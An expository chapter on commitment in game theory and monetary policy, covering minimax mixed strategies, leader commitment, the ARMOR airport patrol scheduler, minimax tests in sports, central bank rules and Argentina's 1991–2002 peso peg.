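John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, a player can announce her best mixture in advance and lose nothing by it, as long as she hides the result of each draw. If the burglar learns where the guard is every night before he attacks, he gains 1 on the three nights in four when she is at A and 3 on the others, an average of 1.5. That is twice what she loses when the draws stay secret. Always covering A would lose her only 1, so she should stop randomising if her schedule leaks.

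### When a leader can safely announce a mixture

Interests are rarely so completely opposed. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, studied two-player games in general when one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other gives a best response. They found that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game where both players choose at once.

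The reasoning is short for most games.

1. Take any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and let the leader commit to the mixture he uses in it.
2. The follower already expected this mixture, so her best responses to it are the same as before.
3. If she was randomising among several of them, at least one gives the leader his old average payoff or more.
4. If that response only ties with others for her, he can tilt his mixture slightly so that she strictly prefers it. This costs him as little as he likes.

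The leader may also find a different mixture that does better still.

The fourth step fails in games with special ties. Suppose the follower earns the same whatever happens, and the leader gets 5 if the follower picks left and 0 if the follower picks right. The leader can't give the follower a reason to pick left, so the leader may get anything from 0 to 5 with or without a commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir therefore compare the whole range of the leader's possible payoffs. Committing can't lower the top or the bottom of that range, though a leader who was getting 5 could still end up with less.

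The result also requires that the game have only two players. Suppose a thief leaves a building by one of two doors, and two officers catch him only if both wait at the door he uses. If nobody commits, the game has an equilibrium in which all three choose at random and the officers catch him one time in four. In its other equilibria, both officers wait at one door and he escapes by the other. If they see him commit to a coin toss, they can both wait at the left door and catch him half the time. Without the commitment, he would respond by using the right door. Committing to other odds doesn't help him if both officers go to the door he is more likely to use.

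The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used this small example in 2006 to show how much a mixture can add to the leader's payoff, which is listed first.

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader picks bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, the leader picks top, the follower picks left, and he gets 2. If he commits to bottom, she picks right and he gets 3. If he commits to picking top and bottom with equal probability, she expects 0.5 from either column, and he averages 3.5 if she picks right. He can remove the tie by picking top 49 per cent of the time, which makes right strictly better for her and still gives him an average of 3.49.

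*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends this work to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Payments wouldn't help here, because to keep the follower on the right while picking top more than half the time, the leader would have to pay her 2 for every 1 he gained.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

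Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this kind of calculation since August 2007. They don't have enough officers to watch every road into the airport, and their old routine was easy to learn. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) reports that a checkpoint that was active one day would be inactive the next. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes a fixed sequence of checkpoints that eventually repeated, with each checkpoint staying in place all day.

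The program that replaced this routine, ARMOR, treats the police as a leader who commits to a mixture and each attacker as a follower who has observed it. It accounts for attackers with different aims and abilities, the traffic on each road, and the damage an attack there could do. It then calculates the best mixture and draws a schedule from it. In an illustration by Pita and colleagues, the police can open two of three checkpoints, and one matters much less than the other two. The program might pick the two important ones 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent. A separate version assigns dog teams to terminals.

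The weights matter because equal odds can be a poor choice. If the guard tossed a coin between A and B, the burglar would attack A and gain 1.5, so the guard would do better by always covering A. At the airport, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's mixtures with uniform ones, which gave every option the same probability. On their measure of expected reward for one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, and six teams scheduled uniformly scored −1.47.

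These scores come from the same model that ARMOR uses to choose its schedules. Since ARMOR finds the best mixture in that model, a uniform mixture could at best have tied. The comparison shows how much the weights matter if the model is right, but not whether real attackers behave as the model assumes.

Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, report a more independent test. People played a game in which they tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. Their information about the pirates' strategy ranged from none to a perfect view. ARMOR's mixtures earned more than uniform ones in every condition. At the airport, checkpoint officers found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, but there was no comparison without the program, and nobody can count the attacks it deterred.

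ARMOR received a good deal of press coverage, but this shouldn't weaken it, because it was designed for attackers who know the probabilities. Like the guard, the police only have to keep the day's draw secret.

### Are professionals unpredictable enough?

People are bad at producing random sequences, which is one reason to leave the draw to a computer. Professional athletes have more practice than most people at being unpredictable, and they can lose a lot of money if their opponents guess right. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, model a tennis serve as a game in which the server picks a side and the receiver guesses one. The table shows how often the server wins the point in their numerical example, which they chose to resemble real matches.

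| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Server aims left** | 58 per cent | 79 per cent |
| **Server aims right** | 73 per cent | 49 per cent |

A server who aims left about 53 per cent of the time wins 65 per cent of points whatever the receiver does. A server who always aims left is predictable and can count on only 58 per cent, which is 7 fewer points in every hundred.

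Nobody can see which side a receiver has guessed, so Walker and Wooders tested a consequence of the theory. If both players mix as the theory predicts, the server should win the same share of points serving to either side, since otherwise he would gain by serving to the better side more often. They coded ten long matches between top players from videotape and divided the serves in each match by server and by the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 sets. The two win rates differed significantly, at the 5 per cent level, in only one set, though chance alone would produce about two. When they applied the same test to 50 people in a laboratory card game, the win rates differed significantly for ten of them.

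But the tennis players switched sides too often. Successive serves should be independent, and a test of all 40 sets together rejected independence. If the serves had been independent, a pattern at least this strong would have appeared about one time in a thousand.

Switching too often can increase a guard's losses even when she divides her nights between A and B in the right proportions. Suppose she never covers B two nights running, and after a night at A she covers B one time in three. She is still at A three nights in four. But after a night at B, the burglar knows she will be at A, so he attacks B and gains 1. After a night at A, he attacks A and gains 3 one time in three. He therefore averages 1 a night in both cases, as much as if she never left A.

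Footballers did better on this count. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). From the scoring rates, he calculated that kickers should aim at their weaker side 38.5 per cent of the time, and they did so 40.0 per cent of the time. He also found no sign that their choices depended on earlier ones. By his figures, a kicker who mixes the two sides correctly scores about 80 per cent of the time, while one who always aims at his stronger side can be sure of about 70 per cent.

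The strength of this evidence depends on how well the tests could detect departures from the theory. Walker and Wooders calculated that if receivers had guessed left half the time instead of the correct two thirds, their joint test would have detected the error only 58 per cent of the time. In *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon*, Tang, Hsu and Huang (2004) collected more matches, which passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. Yet for a significant number of top players, simple rules based on little information described the serves better than the theory did. In a 2007 comment on *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Hsu, Huang and Tang again found equal win rates, and they found no excessive switching.

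Larger datasets fitted the theory less well. *Nash at Wimbledon*, by Gauriot, Page and Wooders, used ball-tracking records of half a million serves. The data fitted the theory closely for highly ranked men, but not for women or lower-ranked men. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, by Kovash and Levitt (2009), examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched too often. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting the pitching mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

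*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) finds that even the best male tennis players serve less randomly than they appear to. It covers ten of them between 2010 and 2015, and separates points where the server risks losing his service game from the rest. Taken together, the players' choices and win rates departed from minimax theory at the 99 per cent confidence level. Eight of the ten tended to save their better serves for the most important points. Nearly all the significant results disappeared when the same analysis was run without separating points by pressure.

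John McEnroe's serving in the 1980 Wimbledon final shows how this can happen. From one side of the court, he served to Björn Borg's stronger forehand about half the time overall, but only about 20 per cent of the time when he was one point from losing the game. By the end of the tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand before McEnroe served.

A player may have good reasons for this. A serve might work better on an important point if the receiver hasn't seen much of it, so it can make sense to use it sparingly earlier. *Minimax Under Pressure* therefore rules out the simple theory, in which each point stands alone, but doesn't show that the players made mistakes. A distribution that looks constant may vary with something the observer has left out. Here that is the score, and the paper shows that a receiver who knows it can often predict the serve better than one who knows only the overall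 percentages.

### Reneging a little at a time

If Ben sees Anna throw her steering wheel out of the car, he can be sure she has committed herself. A leader's promise to choose actions with set probabilities is much harder to check, because any single action is consistent with it.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the leader has a reason to cheat, because once the follower has settled on the right-hand column, he gets 4 from top and only 3 from bottom. If he promises even odds and then picks top every day, she will soon catch him, since a fair coin lands heads ten times running only about once in a thousand attempts. If he instead picks top 60 per cent of the time, he will have picked it about 60 times after a hundred days. An honest leader would have about a 1 in 35 chance of picking it at least that often. By then the cheat has gained about 10 more in total than he would have by playing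 honestly.

If he picks top only 52 per cent of the time, she needs about 2,500 days to collect equally strong evidence, and he gains about 50 by then. Cheating less each day lets him take more before she can be reasonably sure. She can act sooner on weaker evidence, but then she will often punish an honest leader for bad luck.

The airport's records show that a short run of patrols reveals little. Pita and colleagues list how often police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks.

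| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First week** | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| **Second week** | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

The percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week. If each placement were a separate draw, differences this large would arise about one time in eight even if the odds stayed the same. An observer who saw the police drop checkpoint 4 for a week therefore couldn't tell whether the policy had changed.

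The program's designers were more worried about the police changing the odds by accident. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint, for example because they have a tip about a particular road. Frequent changes would replace the calculated mixture with the officers' own habits, so ARMOR warns them when they require an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one, but leaves the final decision to them. Taylor and colleagues report that officers hadn't modified the recommended schedules.

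How much reneging hurts the leader depends on how much he gained by committing. If Conitzer and Sandholm's follower stops believing in the even mixture, the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to 2. The guard, by contrast, loses 0.75 with her best mixture whether or not the burglar believes her announcement, so she needs no reputation for honesty. If she secretly covers A nine nights in ten and he notices, he attacks B and gains 0.9.

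Many leaders have no reason to cheat. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, apart from games with special ties, if the best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best response form an equilibrium. Anna's commitment to go straight is an example. The result doesn't cover Bagwell's leader, who commits to S but would rather pick C once the follower has picked S, because S isn't his best commitment. The follower will pick S as long as the leader picks it at least half the time, so the leader could average 5.5 instead of 5 by committing to an even mixture of S and C. He would then have the same temptation as Conitzer and Sandholm's leader, and the follower would have the same trouble catching him.

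If a witness trusted by both players watched each draw and stayed silent until the action was over, the leader couldn't replace an unwelcome result. Publishing only the program wouldn't be enough, since the leader could run it repeatedly until it produced a schedule he liked.

### Opponents who simulate the guard

So far the burglar has relied on the guard's past patrols or her announced odds, but he might instead be able to simulate her reasoning. In recent discussions of AI agents, simulating another agent's reasoning in order to act contrary to whatever it would have predicted is called diagonalization. This uses the diagonal step in Nesov's proposal against another agent. Poker players do something looser when they try to think one level further than their opponents.

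Suppose the guard tries to forecast the burglar's target and cover it. The burglar runs a copy of her reasoning, sees which target she will cover, and attacks the other. If she forecasts B, he attacks A and she loses 3. If she forecasts A, he attacks B and she loses 1. A guard who sometimes forecasts B therefore does worse than one who always stays at A. Thinking harder doesn't help her if his copy includes the extra thought.

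Two agents may be able to predict each other, provided neither is set on defying the other's prediction. FairBots can each prove what the other will do, and neither is designed to make the other's prediction wrong. The burglar is as well protected when the guard makes no definite forecast as when she makes a false one, and she may make none if she understands what he is doing.

She can still see, without predicting which target he will attack, that he will exploit any definite answer she reaches, and that is reason enough to randomise. If she covers A with probability 3/4, her expected loss is 0.75 whichever target he attacks, so she no longer needs to predict his choice. He can learn by simulating her that she will randomise, but not which target she will end up covering.

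Randomizing protects the guard only if the burglar's simulation of her can't reproduce the draws. Many programs generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number called a seed. If the guard's schedule comes from such a program and the burglar has both the rule and the seed, he can reproduce every draw. She still covers A three nights in four, and her schedule looks random to anyone else, but he can predict it as well as if she had posted it on the door, so she loses 1.5 a night.

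## A central bank that fixes its policy in advance

The guard loses by being predictable because the burglar uses what he knows against her. A central bank that fixes its policy can lose even if nobody exploits this, because the policy stays the same when the economy changes.

Central banks fix their policies anyway because of a problem that *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, it does better to protect them than to let them flood. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, as with the hitchhiker's promise to pay.

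Promises of low inflation are time-inconsistent too. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people and produce more. A bank that has persuaded everyone to expect low inflation can therefore raise output by creating higher inflation.

Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that with about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, each 1 per cent of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. They stressed that even a central bank with ordinary preferences can be tempted, because taxes and unemployment benefits can hold output below the level people would like, and a surprise would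 then benefit the public as well as the government. But the public understands the temptation and comes to expect the inflation, so it doesn't surprise them.

### What the bank gains and loses

A small model can separate the benefit of commitment from the cost of constancy. Measure output from its normal level, so that

output = inflation − expected inflation + shock.

The shock stands for events such as a bad harvest or a collapse in exports. It averages zero and has variance v, which measures how large shocks tend to be. The public forms its expectation before the shock, and the bank sees the shock before choosing inflation. The bank wants inflation to be zero and output to be k above normal, and its loss is

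inflation² + (output − k)².

Take k = 2 and suppose for now that there are no shocks. If the public expects zero inflation and the bank delivers it, output is normal and the loss is 4. If the bank instead picks inflation of 1, output rises to 1 and the loss is only 2. But if the public expected 1, the bank would prefer 1.5, and if the public expected 1.5, the bank would prefer 1.75. The bank's preferred inflation matches what the public expects only at 2. Output is then back to normal, and the loss is 8.

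With shocks, three policies are worth comparing.

1. **Choosing afresh each time.** The bank's best inflation rate is half of (expected inflation + k − shock). Since shocks average zero, the public can be right on average only if it expects k. Inflation is then k − shock/2 and output is shock/2. The loss is 2(k − shock/2)², which averages 2k² + v/2.
2. **Inflation fixed at zero.** The public expects zero, so output equals the shock. The loss is (shock − k)², which averages k² + v.
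3. **A rule that responds to the shock.** The bank commits to inflation of −shock/2. The public still expects zero, because this averages zero, and output is shock/2. Inflation and output each contribute v/4 to the average loss, which comes to k² + v/2.

| Policy | Average loss | k = 2, v = 4 | k = 2, v = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing afresh** | 2k² + v/2 | 10 | 16 |
| **Zero inflation** | k² + v | 8 | 20 |
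| **Responsive rule** | k² + v/2 | 6 | 12 |

The first and third banks respond to shocks in the same way. They differ only in that the first has average inflation of k, which brings no extra output, so commitment reduces the average loss by k². The second and third banks are both committed and both have average inflation of zero, but the second lets each shock fall entirely on output, while the third splits it equally between output and inflation. Because losses grow with the square of each deviation, splitting a shock equally halves the loss it causes. Constancy therefore raises the average loss by v/2.

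Fixing inflation at zero is better than having no commitment only if v is below 2k², which is 8 here. The constant bank ranks second in the calm economy and last in the volatile one, even though nobody has tried to exploit it.

The public can predict the first bank too. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) treats discretion as one kind of rule, under which the government makes no guarantees about what it will do later. People who face such a bank correctly expect inflation of 2, much as the driver could expect a hitchhiker to refuse to pay. The bank would do better if it were equally predictable at a lower rate.

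### Why the better rule is harder to check

The responsive rule does better than zero inflation at every positive v, but people can check a promise of zero inflation by looking at inflation alone. If prices rise by 1 per cent, the bank has broken its promise. If the bank has instead promised to respond to shocks, a 1 per cent rise keeps the promise after a shock of −2 but breaks it if there was no shock.

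Suppose there is no shock this year. The rule then requires zero inflation, which gives a loss of 4. If the bank instead claims that it saw a shock of −2, it can set inflation at 1 and cut the loss to 2. Whatever the shock, the bank reduces its loss by 2 when it adds 1 to the inflation the rule prescribes, as long as the public still expects zero inflation.

A cautious bank would add only 0.5, which gains it 1.5 of the available 2. With v = 4, inflation under the rule typically differs from its average by about 1 in a given year. It would therefore take about 16 years to distinguish an extra 0.5 a year clearly from chance. The follower in Conitzer and Sandholm's game was slow to catch a leader who cheated slightly for the same reason.

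In the model, anyone who saw output could work out the shock by subtraction. In practice, output figures arrive late, statisticians revise them, and economists disagree about what level of output is normal. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules that are simple and easy to understand, so that any deviation is obvious. They also suggested that Congress could write the rules for monetary and fiscal policy into law, with changes taking effect only after two years.

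The rule is also unpleasant to follow in good years. After a shock of +2, the bank must make prices fall by 1 per cent, although it could achieve zero inflation and output of 2, exactly what it wants. Barro and Gordon found the same in their own best rule, under which the bank must sometimes "bite the bullet" and cause lower inflation than the public expects. If the bank didn't do this in good years but still raised inflation in bad ones, the public would expect positive inflation on average, and raising inflation in bad years would increase output by less.

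### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes changing who makes the decision. It argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation compared with employment. This banker still makes each decision afresh, so nobody has to check whether she follows a rule.

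Suppose she multiplies the inflation term in the loss by c. Average inflation falls from k to k/c, but she offsets only 1/(1 + c) of each shock. With c = 3 in the calm economy, average inflation falls from 2 to about 0.67, and she offsets a quarter of each shock instead of the half that a banker with society's preferences would offset. Society's average loss is then about 6.9, lower than with either choosing afresh or fixing inflation at zero. In the volatile economy the best weight is lower, about 2, and the loss is about 13.9.

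Rogoff showed that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. A banker who cared only about inflation would hold it at zero, with all the disadvantages of a constant policy.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues instead for appointing a banker who weighs inflation and output as society does but aims for lower inflation than society wants. In the model, a banker who aims for −2 per cent ends up with average inflation of zero and responds fully to shocks, so losses are 6 and 12, the same as under the responsive rule. This works only if she really wants prices to fall by 2 per cent a year. If she privately prefers zero inflation, as everyone else does, she will again be tempted to inflate.

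An appointment also binds a government only if the government can't easily reverse it. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees rejected his idea on these grounds, arguing that an independent bank was only a veil that the government could remove whenever it liked. He had thought the friction of removing it might be enough to bind the government.

The evidence mostly favours Rogoff. *Central bank independence* (Nagel, 2026), a speech by the president of Germany's Bundesbank, reviews several decades of studies. An early study of sixteen rich countries, by Alesina and Summers, found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation without weaker growth. Critics answered that countries which dislike inflation may choose both independent banks and low inflation. Later studies that tried to allow for this usually found a smaller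 but still significant effect. A law protecting central bank governors does little good if presidents replace them anyway, and when Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti looked at developing countries, they found that low turnover of governors predicted lower inflation but legal independence didn't.

### Rules with a way out

Even a carefully written rule may rest on assumptions about the economy that go out of date. Kydland and Prescott thought that until economists understood business cycles better, constant growth in the money supply would be safer than active policy. The economist Milton Friedman had wanted to put such a rule into the US constitution. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because later changes in how people make payments made the demand for money extremely unstable.

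An escape clause lets the bank abandon its rule in extreme circumstances. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann combined this with Rogoff's banker, who dislikes inflation. In her model, the government appoints this banker and can override the banker's decisions, but it loses something by doing so. After an ordinary shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overriding. After an extreme one it would gain more than it lost, so the banker accommodates the shock to avoid being overridden.

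A simpler version shows how large the penalty should be. Suppose there is no shock in 96 years out of 100, and a shock of +10 or −10, equally often, in the other four. The variance is again 4, so the earlier policies still lose 10, 8 and 6. Now suppose the bank promises zero inflation but can choose freely in any year if it accepts a penalty of 10.

- In a year with no shock, breaking the promise saves it about 2, so it keeps the promise.
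- After a shock of +10 or −10, breaking the promise saves at least 31, so it pays the penalty and chooses freely.
- The public expects average inflation of only about 0.04, because the bank rarely uses the clause.

The average loss, including the penalties, is about 6.5, almost as low as under the responsive rule. The public only has to recognise a disaster, which is much easier than measuring every small shock.

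A penalty of 3 would exceed the gain of about 2 in a normal year, but it would be too small if people began to fear that the bank would use the clause every year. They would then expect inflation of 2. If the bank keeps inflation at zero, output falls to −2 and the loss is 16. If it gives in, the loss is 8 plus the penalty of 3, or 11. It therefore gives in, and the fear proves correct. With a penalty of 10, the loss from giving in would be 18, so the bank would keep inflation at zero and people would have no reason for the fear.

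### Limits in place of fixed actions

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the same choice in a more general form. A person decides today which options to leave open for tomorrow. She expects to have learned something useful by then, such as how badly she needs money, but she also expects to be tempted to overspend. If others could verify her needs, she could sign a contract that allowed extra spending only when she needed it. But only she knows her needs, so she can also use any option she leaves open for a real need when she is merely tempted.

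Amador and colleagues found conditions under which the best solution is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it. People with modest needs save more than the minimum and adjust the amount to their circumstances, while those with the greatest needs all save exactly the minimum. The rule sets no maximum because people are never tempted to save too much. The same reasoning can support a spending cap for governments that value spending more than their citizens do.

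The results depend on the conditions assumed. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of them and showed that the best arrangement sometimes includes deliberate waste, such as making the person forfeit some money if she claims a great need. Halac and Yared extended the analysis to governments whose shocks persist from one period to the next, and noted that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency.

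Athey, Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe found that the best rule for a central bank with private information about the economy is a cap on inflation. The more tempted the bank is to inflate, the less freedom it should have, and past a certain point it should have none.

Suppose that the shock in the model is +2 or −2 with equal chances, so that v is 4, and that the law caps inflation at 1. After a bad shock, the bank would like inflation above 1 but stops at the cap. After a good shock, the cap does not bind and it chooses about 0.33. The public expects the average, about 0.67, and the average loss is about 7.3. That loss is 0.7 lower than with inflation fixed at zero and 1.3 higher than under the responsive rule, but anyone can check whether the bank has kept to the cap without knowing the shock.

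### A bank that might renege

Under all these arrangements, the bank or its government might still break its promise. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models this risk with a bank that announces the best plan it can, then reneges with a fixed probability that the public knows.

In the small model, a bank that promises the responsive rule and reneges with probability s has an average loss of 2k²/(2 − s) + v/2. With k = 2 and v = 4, a bank that never reneges loses 6 and one that always does loses 10. One that reneges a tenth of the time loses about 6.2, and one that reneges half the time loses about 7.3, which still keeps two thirds of the benefit of commitment. The promise is worth something as long as the public expects less inflation than it would from a bank that had promised nothing, even if it doesn't treat the bank as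 a constant.

This calculation assumes that the probability of the bank breaking its promise stays the same however bad conditions become. In practice, that probability tends to rise when keeping the promise would do the most harm.

### Argentina's peso

In 1990 consumer prices in Argentina rose by more than 2,300 per cent. Several governments had promised to end inflation and failed, so another promise would have had little effect. In March 1991 Congress passed a law that fixed the exchange rate at 10,000 australes to the US dollar from 1 April. At the start of 1992 a new peso replaced the austral at a rate of 1 to 10,000, which made one peso worth one dollar.

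The law obliged the central bank to exchange pesos for dollars at this rate and to hold reserves, mostly in foreign currency, against the pesos it issued. It could no longer simply print money to pay the government's bills. Anyone could check the exchange rate, and changing it would take another act of Congress.

Inflation fell to about 25 per cent in 1992, about 4 per cent in 1994 and almost zero in 1996. The economy grew by roughly a third between 1990 and 1994. Privatisation and plentiful foreign lending contributed to the growth, but the peg clearly brought inflation down, which earlier promises had failed to do. In the model's terms, k² was enormous, so a constant that removed most of it was worthwhile even if it responded badly to shocks.

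The first large shock came from Mexico, which devalued its currency in December 1994. Frightened savers withdrew almost a fifth of the deposits in Argentina's banks within a few months. The central bank had limited ability to issue pesos to support the banks. In 1995 the economy shrank by nearly 3 per cent and unemployment passed 18 per cent. The government kept the peg, which persuaded many people that it would do so whatever happened.

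Later shocks lasted longer. In January 1999 Brazil, which bought almost a third of Argentina's exports, let its currency float, and within weeks the real had lost about 40 per cent of its value against the dollar. The dollar was also rising against the euro, and the peso, which was pegged to the dollar, rose with it. Argentine goods became expensive in Brazil and the euro area. Because its exchange rate was fixed, Argentina could not let the peso fall, and could become competitive again only through lower wages and prices. Its prices were falling by about 1 per cent a year. At that pace, closing a gap of 20 per cent would take 22 years if prices abroad stood still. The economy shrank in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and unemployment returned to 18 per cent.

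Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on the peg. Public debt rose from about a third of national output in the mid-1990s to more than half by 2001, and a government with less debt could have borrowed to soften the recession. The peg left the government with few ways to respond to the recession other than borrowing, though it didn't cause all of the rise in debt.

### Pricing the chance of a break

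If lenders had been certain of the peg, a loan in pesos would have carried the same interest rate as an equally safe loan in dollars. Peso loans usually paid more, and the difference gives a rough estimate of the chance that lenders put on a break. Suppose a one-year loan pays 8 per cent in dollars and 12.5 per cent in pesos, and lenders think the peso would lose half its value if the peg broke. With a probability h of a break, lending 100 in pesos returns 112.5 × (1 − h/2) dollars on average. This equals the 108 from a dollar loan when h is 8 per cent. (The true figure would be lower if lenders also wanted extra pay for bearing the risk.)

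The gap between peso and dollar interest rates widened in 1995, narrowed once the peg had survived, and widened sharply again in 2001. By November 2001 the Argentine government's dollar bonds yielded over 20 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. That figure mainly measured the risk that the government wouldn't repay its debts, but many investors expected default and devaluation to come together.

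These doubts made the peg more expensive to keep, as with the bank whose penalty was only 3. High interest rates pushed firms towards bankruptcy, and people who feared for their savings took dollars out of the banks, which drained the reserves behind the peso. A lender had reason to withdraw his money if he thought other people would withdraw theirs first, even if he didn't believe that the government wanted to devalue.

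### How the government broke it

The law had made leaving the peg painful as well as illegal. Because people trusted the rate, they had written most bank loans and deposits in dollars. A firm that earned pesos and owed $100,000 would owe 350,000 pesos if the dollar rose to 3.50. Leaving the peg would therefore cause mass bankruptcy, and the harm would be greater with every dollar contract that people signed because they expected the government to keep the peg.

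The government weakened the arrangement before abandoning it. In April 2001 it removed the governor of the central bank. In June Congress voted to tie the peso half to the euro once the euro reached one dollar, and exporters began to receive a subsidy that worked like a small devaluation. These steps were meant to relieve the economy, but they also showed savers that the rate could be changed. A law that took effect in September declared bank deposits untouchable. In early December, after a run on the banks, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week.

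More than 30 people died in the riots that followed, and the president resigned on 20 December. Three days later his successor announced that Argentina would stop paying its foreign debts. On 6 January 2002, under another president, Congress repealed the one-to-one rate. The government first set an official rate of 1.40 pesos to the dollar, then let the peso float in February. By the end of June a dollar cost about 3.80 pesos.

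The government also rewrote the contracts that had made devaluation painful. It converted dollar loans from Argentine banks into pesos at one peso per dollar, and dollar deposits at 1.40. At June's exchange rate, and before later adjustments for inflation, a $100,000 debt was worth about $26,000 and a $100,000 deposit about $37,000. The borrowers' penalty for a broken peg had depended on contracts that Congress could change, so it was no more binding than the peg it was supposed to protect. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, because the third party could cancel the bet.

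In 2002 the economy shrank by about 11 per cent and prices rose by about 40 per cent. Output then grew by almost 9 per cent in 2003. Ending the peso's fixed exchange rate in 1997, when the economy was growing by 8 per cent, would probably have done much less damage. But the government had no emergency to justify it then, and savers had put their money in the banks on the understanding that the rate would never change.
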